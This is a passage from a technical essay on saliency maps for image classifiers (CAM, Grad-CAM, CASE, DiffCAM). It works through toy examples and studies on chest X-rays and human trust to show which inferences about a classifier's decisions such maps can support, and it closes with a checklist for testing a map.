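This projection can give a different result from subtracting the rival's map, as the small network shows. With the original fur weight of 2, the channel weights are (2, −1, 2) for "cat" and (−1, 2, 2) for "dog". Their dot product is −2 − 2 + 4 = 0, so the projection removes nothing and the map stays at (4, 1, 0). Both classes give fur a weight of 2, but their opposite weights for ears and muzzles cancel fur's contribution to the dot product.

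With a fur weight of 5, the projection works as intended. The weights for "cat" become (2.7, −2.4, 1.5) and the map before the ReLU is (4.2, −0.9, 0), so the ReLU removes the dog. With a fur weight of 1, the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, so removing the shared direction adds half of the dog's weights. The map changes from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 1.5, 0), which marks the dog where CAM did not. Since the three networks make the same predictions, Srinivas and Fleuret's objection also applies to CASE.

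Classes that a network often confuses probably have similar gradients, so the last case may be rare with the rivals that *CASE* selects. Williamson and colleagues checked for the opposite problem, where the target's gradient is so close to the average that almost nothing remains, and found it in none of 4,774 maps. The results changed little whether they used 1, 3, 5 or 10 rivals.

A more practical limit is that the rivals depend on the target class, not on the photograph. A network probably confuses "tiger cat" mostly with other kinds of cat. The map for "tiger cat" would leave out the features these cats share, even in a photograph where the only serious competitor is a boxer dog. Wang and Wang's softmax weights avoid this because they are computed from the photograph's logits.

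In the earlier test that covered the marked pixels, CASE did worse than Layer-CAM and Score-CAM on VGG-19. It did better than other methods on ConvNeXt, where the probability fell by a mean of 0.205, compared with 0.170 for Ablation-CAM and 0.169 for Layer-CAM. CASE also produced the largest fall on ResNet-50, 0.141, but the margin was not significant. Williamson and colleagues accept the VGG-19 results as failures on this measure and recommend ordinary methods on some networks when the aim is to find the pixels that lower the probability most.

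#### DiffCAM

Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM* (2025), compare the photograph with other photographs instead of comparing classes. The user chooses a reference group, such as images of a rival class. Let $z$ be the list of channel averages for the photograph, $\mu$ the mean of these lists over the group, and $V$ a matrix that records how the channels vary within the group. The channel weights are

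$$w = V^{-1}(z - \mu)$$

A channel gets a large weight if the photograph differs strongly from the group in a respect that varies little within the group. The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps.

Li and colleagues motivate the contrastive approach with a student who fails a language test despite a good writing score. If the result depends mostly on writing, the gradient identifies writing as the quickest way to change it. But the student writes as well as those who passed and reads much worse, so comparing the student with them identifies reading instead.

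The formula contains no logit, so the map depends on the reference group and not on a target class. Suppose the channels in the small network vary equally and independently. Compared with photographs of a dog alone, the photograph of both animals has extra ears and fur, and the map is proportional to (2, 1, 0). Compared with photographs of a cat alone, it is proportional to (1, 2, 0). The first map marks the dog because the photograph contains more fur than the reference, whatever weight the classifier gives to fur.

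This makes *DiffCAM* usable on networks that have no classes, such as those trained without labels. It also means the map can mark a feature the classifier ignores. In the student example, the student differs in reading from those who passed, but reading could not explain the failure if the test gave it no weight.

On 500 ImageNet photographs, the overlap between the map and the box around the object was 0.534 for DiffCAM, 0.535 for Layer-CAM and 0.528 for Grad-CAM with ResNet-50. With Inception-v3, it was 0.583 for both DiffCAM and Layer-CAM and 0.524 for Grad-CAM. DiffCAM also located pneumonia on chest X-rays better than Grad-CAM, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.492 against 0.467. To test instead how faithfully the maps explain the classifier's own score, Li and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels in 1,000 photographs. DiffCAM did about as well as the other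 methods, so comparing photographs brought no clear gain in faithfulness.

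## What a map allows one to say about a decision

People usually consult a heat map to learn what the classifier used to make a decision, whether it can separate two classes, or whether to believe its answer. Four inferences are common, and each relies on assumptions that hold for only some kinds of map.

### "The dog is bright in the cat map, so the model used the dog as evidence for cat"

This inference needs three premises.

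1. **The map depends on the target class.** Guided backpropagation fails here, because it would mark the dog for almost any target.
2. **A bright region raises the target's score.** The plain gradient fails here, because it measures sensitivity and its usual display drops the sign. *Chester* (2019), which describes a chest X-ray tool, keeps only positive derivatives. It still warns that the gradient can be high beside a nodule as well as on it, because the neighbouring pixels affect how much the nodule counts.
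3. **A bright cell reflects the pixels beneath it.** Any map from a late layer can fail here, since each cell depends on a wide patch of the photograph. Grad-CAM can also fail because it averages gradients over locations.

CAM meets the first two premises exactly. If the dog is bright in an unscaled CAM for "cat", the cells there add to the "cat" logit, perhaps because the dog has fur. But they may add even more to the "dog" logit, so only a contrastive map can show whether they raised the "cat" logit more than the "dog" logit.

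### "The maps for two classes are the same, so the model cannot tell them apart"

If guided backpropagation produces identical maps for two classes, we can infer nothing about the classifier from the match. An inference from identical class activation maps assumes that whatever makes the two classes' scores differ is visible in the maps, but it can disappear in two ways.

Rescaling removes differences in strength between maps. If two classes have CAMs of (4, 1, 0) and (2, 0.5, 0), their rescaled maps are identical, but a softmax over the two logits gives probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30.

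Adding up the channels hides the difference between features in the same place. The score for one bird species may depend on the colour of the beak, and the score for another on its shape. The maps for both species then mark the beak, even though their scores could differ clearly on a second photograph with a different beak.

If two classes have identical unscaled CAMs for a photograph, one can conclude that their logits differ only by their constants, because the average of each map is the logit without the constant. *CASE* opens with nearly identical Grad-CAM maps for a network's two most likely classes and attributes the similarity to the method, not the network. That is reasonable, since the network did rank one class above the other.

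### "The map sits on the right object, so the decision was sound"

Even a perfectly faithful map shows only where the evidence lies. If a network mistakes a cat's ears for a fox's, its "fox" map should mark the ears. *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of an octopus that VGG-16 labels "eel" with 70% probability. SmoothGrad's map mostly marks the animal, even though the label is wrong.

It is no safer to infer a bad decision from a badly placed map. In another example from the chapter, VGG-16 assigns the label "greyhound", with a probability of 35%, to a photograph of a dog guarding a book. The gradient map and SmoothGrad mark the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marks only the area of the book. The chapter says that Grad-CAM's map makes no sense, but also that such explanations have no ground truth. Either the map is wrong or the network used something near the book. Measuring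 the "greyhound" logit with the dog covered, and then with the book covered, would help decide which.

### "This region is dark, so it did not matter"

A region can be dark for a different reason in each kind of map.

| Map | Why a region that matters can be dark |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The response is saturated, so a slight change has no effect |
| Grad-CAM | The final ReLU sets evidence against the target to zero |
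| CAM | Evidence for and against the target cancels within a cell |
| Contrastive map | The likeliest classes share the feature |
| Any map scaled to its own maximum | One very strong spot makes the others look faint |

Even if the region has no effect on the target's logit, it may have decided the prediction by raising another class's logit.

### A misclassified photograph

Selvaraju and colleagues collected ImageNet photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified and drew Guided Grad-CAM maps for both the correct and the predicted class. They found that some errors came from ambiguous labels, and that many strange predictions looked reasonable once they saw the map. Two such maps can show that each class has some support in the photograph, but not why VGG-16 scored the wrong class higher, especially if each map has its own scale.

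In the three-location network, suppose the photograph's label is "cat", but the dog's muzzle is unusually clear and its channel has the value 2 instead of 1.

| | Cat | Dog | Background | Average (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM for "cat" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| CAM for "dog" | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2.33 |
| "Dog" minus "cat" | −3 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |

The network predicts "dog" with a probability of 0.73, and the dog supplies most of the "dog" logit. The map for the correct class, "cat", marks only the cat, so it doesn't show the dog's effect on the decision. The dog's total contribution to the "cat" logit is zero, because its fur adds 2 and its muzzle subtracts 2. The last row shows the dog's effect on the decision in a single map, whose average is the difference between the two logits.

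### A model that uses the wrong cues

A classifier can also give the right answer for a poor reason. Selvaraju and colleagues asked several question-answering networks what a person in a photograph was hitting. The AlexNet-based network correctly answered "tennis ball", but its map did not mark the ball, and they concluded that it had relied on context. This conclusion depends on the fourth inference, that the ball did not matter because it was dark on the map, and they did not test it by covering the ball. Eriksson and colleagues describe a bird photograph in which the contrastive map for the top species emphasises a few spots of background. They are more careful, and write only that the model might be using these spots.

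In the best-known example of this use of heat maps, from the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. It labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and its maps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

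Anyone could have found the bias without the maps by counting the men and women in each class and sorting the errors by gender. The same counts would have suggested rebalancing the data, and the rebalanced data would have given the same accuracy whatever the maps marked. The pattern of errors points to gender as the cue, but a mark on a face does not, because age, glasses and expression occupy the same pixels.

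The researchers say the maps still gave them the idea of rebalancing the data. In one photograph that both networks classified correctly, the first network's map marked the nurse's face and the second's marked the short sleeves, a difference that accuracy alone could not have revealed. The example is also evidence against the third inference, since the biased network's maps marked the right object, the person.

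### Chest X-rays, where classes do not compete

A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Classifiers for these images therefore usually give each finding its own yes-or-no output in place of a shared softmax. The probability of finding $c$ depends only on its own logit:

$$P_c = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-S_c)}, \qquad \log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = S_c$$

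With a separate sigmoid output for each finding, the logit is the log-odds of "present" against "absent", so a map of the logit is already contrastive. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to single logits does not apply, because adding the same function to every logit would change the predictions. Two findings can have identical maps without conflict, since the network can predict both. Each finding is reported if its logit exceeds a threshold, so there is no runner-up to compare it with.

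*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others outlined it again to provide a human benchmark. For the pointing game, each benchmark radiologist also chose the most representative point of the finding, which was scored in the same way as a map's highest point. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its hit rate was 29.4% below the radiologists', and its overlap with the outlines was 26.6% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions. The classifier was very accurate for support devices such as tubes and wires, yet Grad-CAM's hit rate for them was only 0.357.

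Saporta and colleagues explain why such results are hard to interpret. A map may miss a finding because the classifier relies on something else, which the map shows accurately, or because the classifier uses the right region but the map is wrong. The score is equally low in both cases. They suspect that part of the problem comes from enlarging a 14 × 14 grid to an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, which seems plausible for thin objects such as tubes.

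A map can also mark the right place without reflecting much about the individual image, because many findings tend to appear in the same place. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) turned each map into a box, then compared it with boxes of the same size in random or fixed positions. CAM and Grad-CAM beat these controls on only two to four of seven findings in one dataset and two of eight in another. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position was right every time, so a map on the heart is little evidence that the classifier found anything there. A map can also be better placed but less faithful to the classifier. Qiu built a new map that overlapped the radiologists' boxes better than CAM or Grad-CAM did, but it agreed least with the changes in the classifier's score when parts of the image were covered.

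The most direct test of the third inference is *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026). The researchers trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false. The researchers examined whether a map concentrated on the chest indicated that a reported finding was correct, and compared this indicator with the model's confidence, measured as the distance of the logit from its threshold.

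The table gives the results for the convolutional network. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means the measure is no better than guessing.

| Hospital | Concentration of the map on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

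The maps helped detect errors only in Hanoi, and less than confidence did. Chapagai and colleagues calibrated an error detector at the training hospital and then added the map's concentration, which never raised the same figure by more than 0.011 at any hospital. Adding it made the convolutional network's detector worse in Hanoi, because better-placed maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but with fewer in Hanoi.

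Their explanation follows from the mathematics of CAM, which only spreads a score over locations. A confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. The vision transformer gave much the same result, although it lacks the head that CAM uses.

It is a low standard to require only that the marked area fall within the chest, and a map that marks the exact lesion might be more informative. But someone would have to know where the lesion is to check this, and a hospital that knew would not need the map to detect the error. Some of the training hospital's labels are wrong because software extracted them from written reports, so a few of the "false" findings there were probably real.

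Despite such results, researchers still offer well-placed maps as support for a classifier. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and judged that 95% at least partly matched the expected abnormality. All 100 came from correctly classified X-rays, so the review cannot show whether maps of wrong predictions look worse.

### Whether people notice wrong predictions

A map could still be a useful safeguard if it made people suspicious when the classifier was wrong. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim and colleagues showed people predictions with explanations and asked whether each prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, they accepted 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions were wrong, participants would judge about 53% of them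 correctly for the birds and 58% for ImageNet, compared with 50% by guessing. With the three other kinds of explanation, people also accepted most of the wrong predictions for birds, between 53.6% and 62.8%.

Kim and colleagues found that people often believed wrong predictions accompanied by a map. *CASE* cites this study as evidence that explanations can increase trust in a wrong model, but the study doesn't show how much the map added to people's belief, because it compared the results with chance and not with a group that saw no explanation.

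Selvaraju and colleagues reported a more favourable result. They showed 54 people maps from AlexNet and from the more accurate VGG-16, and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average score favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM maps and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation maps. Guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the class, so much of the judgement probably rested on something other than evidence for the class. The study used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so it did not test whether the maps help people spot errors.

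Newer evidence is mixed. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy on 912 images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps, and that they read about 25% faster. They always read the scans first without maps, so familiarity with the images could explain some or all of the improvement. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

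Trust is also a poor measure of an explanation's value. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students rated how much each gradient map made them trust the classification. A high rating is good only if the classification deserves trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay users and skin-lesion predictions, is better designed for this purpose because it compares people's trust with the system's performance.

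### Checking a map

Four steps test most of the premises behind these inferences.

1. **Name the score.** Write down the target class, whether the map explains its logit or its probability, and what the network predicted. A map for "boxer" can find the dog even when the network is nearly certain that the photograph shows an airliner.
2. **Keep the sign.** Use one colour for positive values and another for negative ones, with zero in the middle. Otherwise evidence against the target looks like evidence for it in a gradient map, and like no evidence in Grad-CAM.
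3. **Show the target and the runner-up on one scale, along with their difference.** Separate scales can make a weak class look as well supported as the winner. For an X-ray with yes-or-no outputs, report how far the logit is from its threshold instead.
4. **Cover the marked region and measure both scores.** This is the only step that tests the network's behaviour and not just the map. If the region favours the target over the runner-up, covering it should lower the target's logit more.

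The misclassified photograph shows why the last step needs both scores. Here, covering a location means setting its channels to zero.

| Covered | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.33 | 2.33 | 0.73 |
| Dog | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Cat | 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 |

Covering the dog changes the prediction but leaves the "cat" logit unchanged, so someone who measured only that logit would miss the dog's effect. It also helps to cover a region of the same size elsewhere, because any patch may disturb the network, and to cover a region that is dark on the map before claiming that it did not matter.

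The main weakness of covering part of an image is that the altered image is unlike the training data, so the network may respond to the patch itself. A black rectangle on a chest X-ray could resemble the dark area that air leaves around a collapsed lung. Eriksson and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted standard for filling the gap. In their bird experiment, a blur, zeros and the average colour gave average probabilities within about 0.04 of one another. A result is more credible when several fillings agree, although all of them are artificial.

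The result also depends on the size of the patch, and another size may give a different result for a small object. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps, which is a choice about appearance.

Covering one region at a time can also miss evidence that the image contains twice. *Saliency Maps* describes a unit whose output is the sum of two inputs but never exceeds 1. If both inputs are 1, covering either one leaves the output at 1, and only covering both reveals that the output depends on them. The same may be true of a cat with two visible ears, so one should cover both ears together before concluding that they did not matter.
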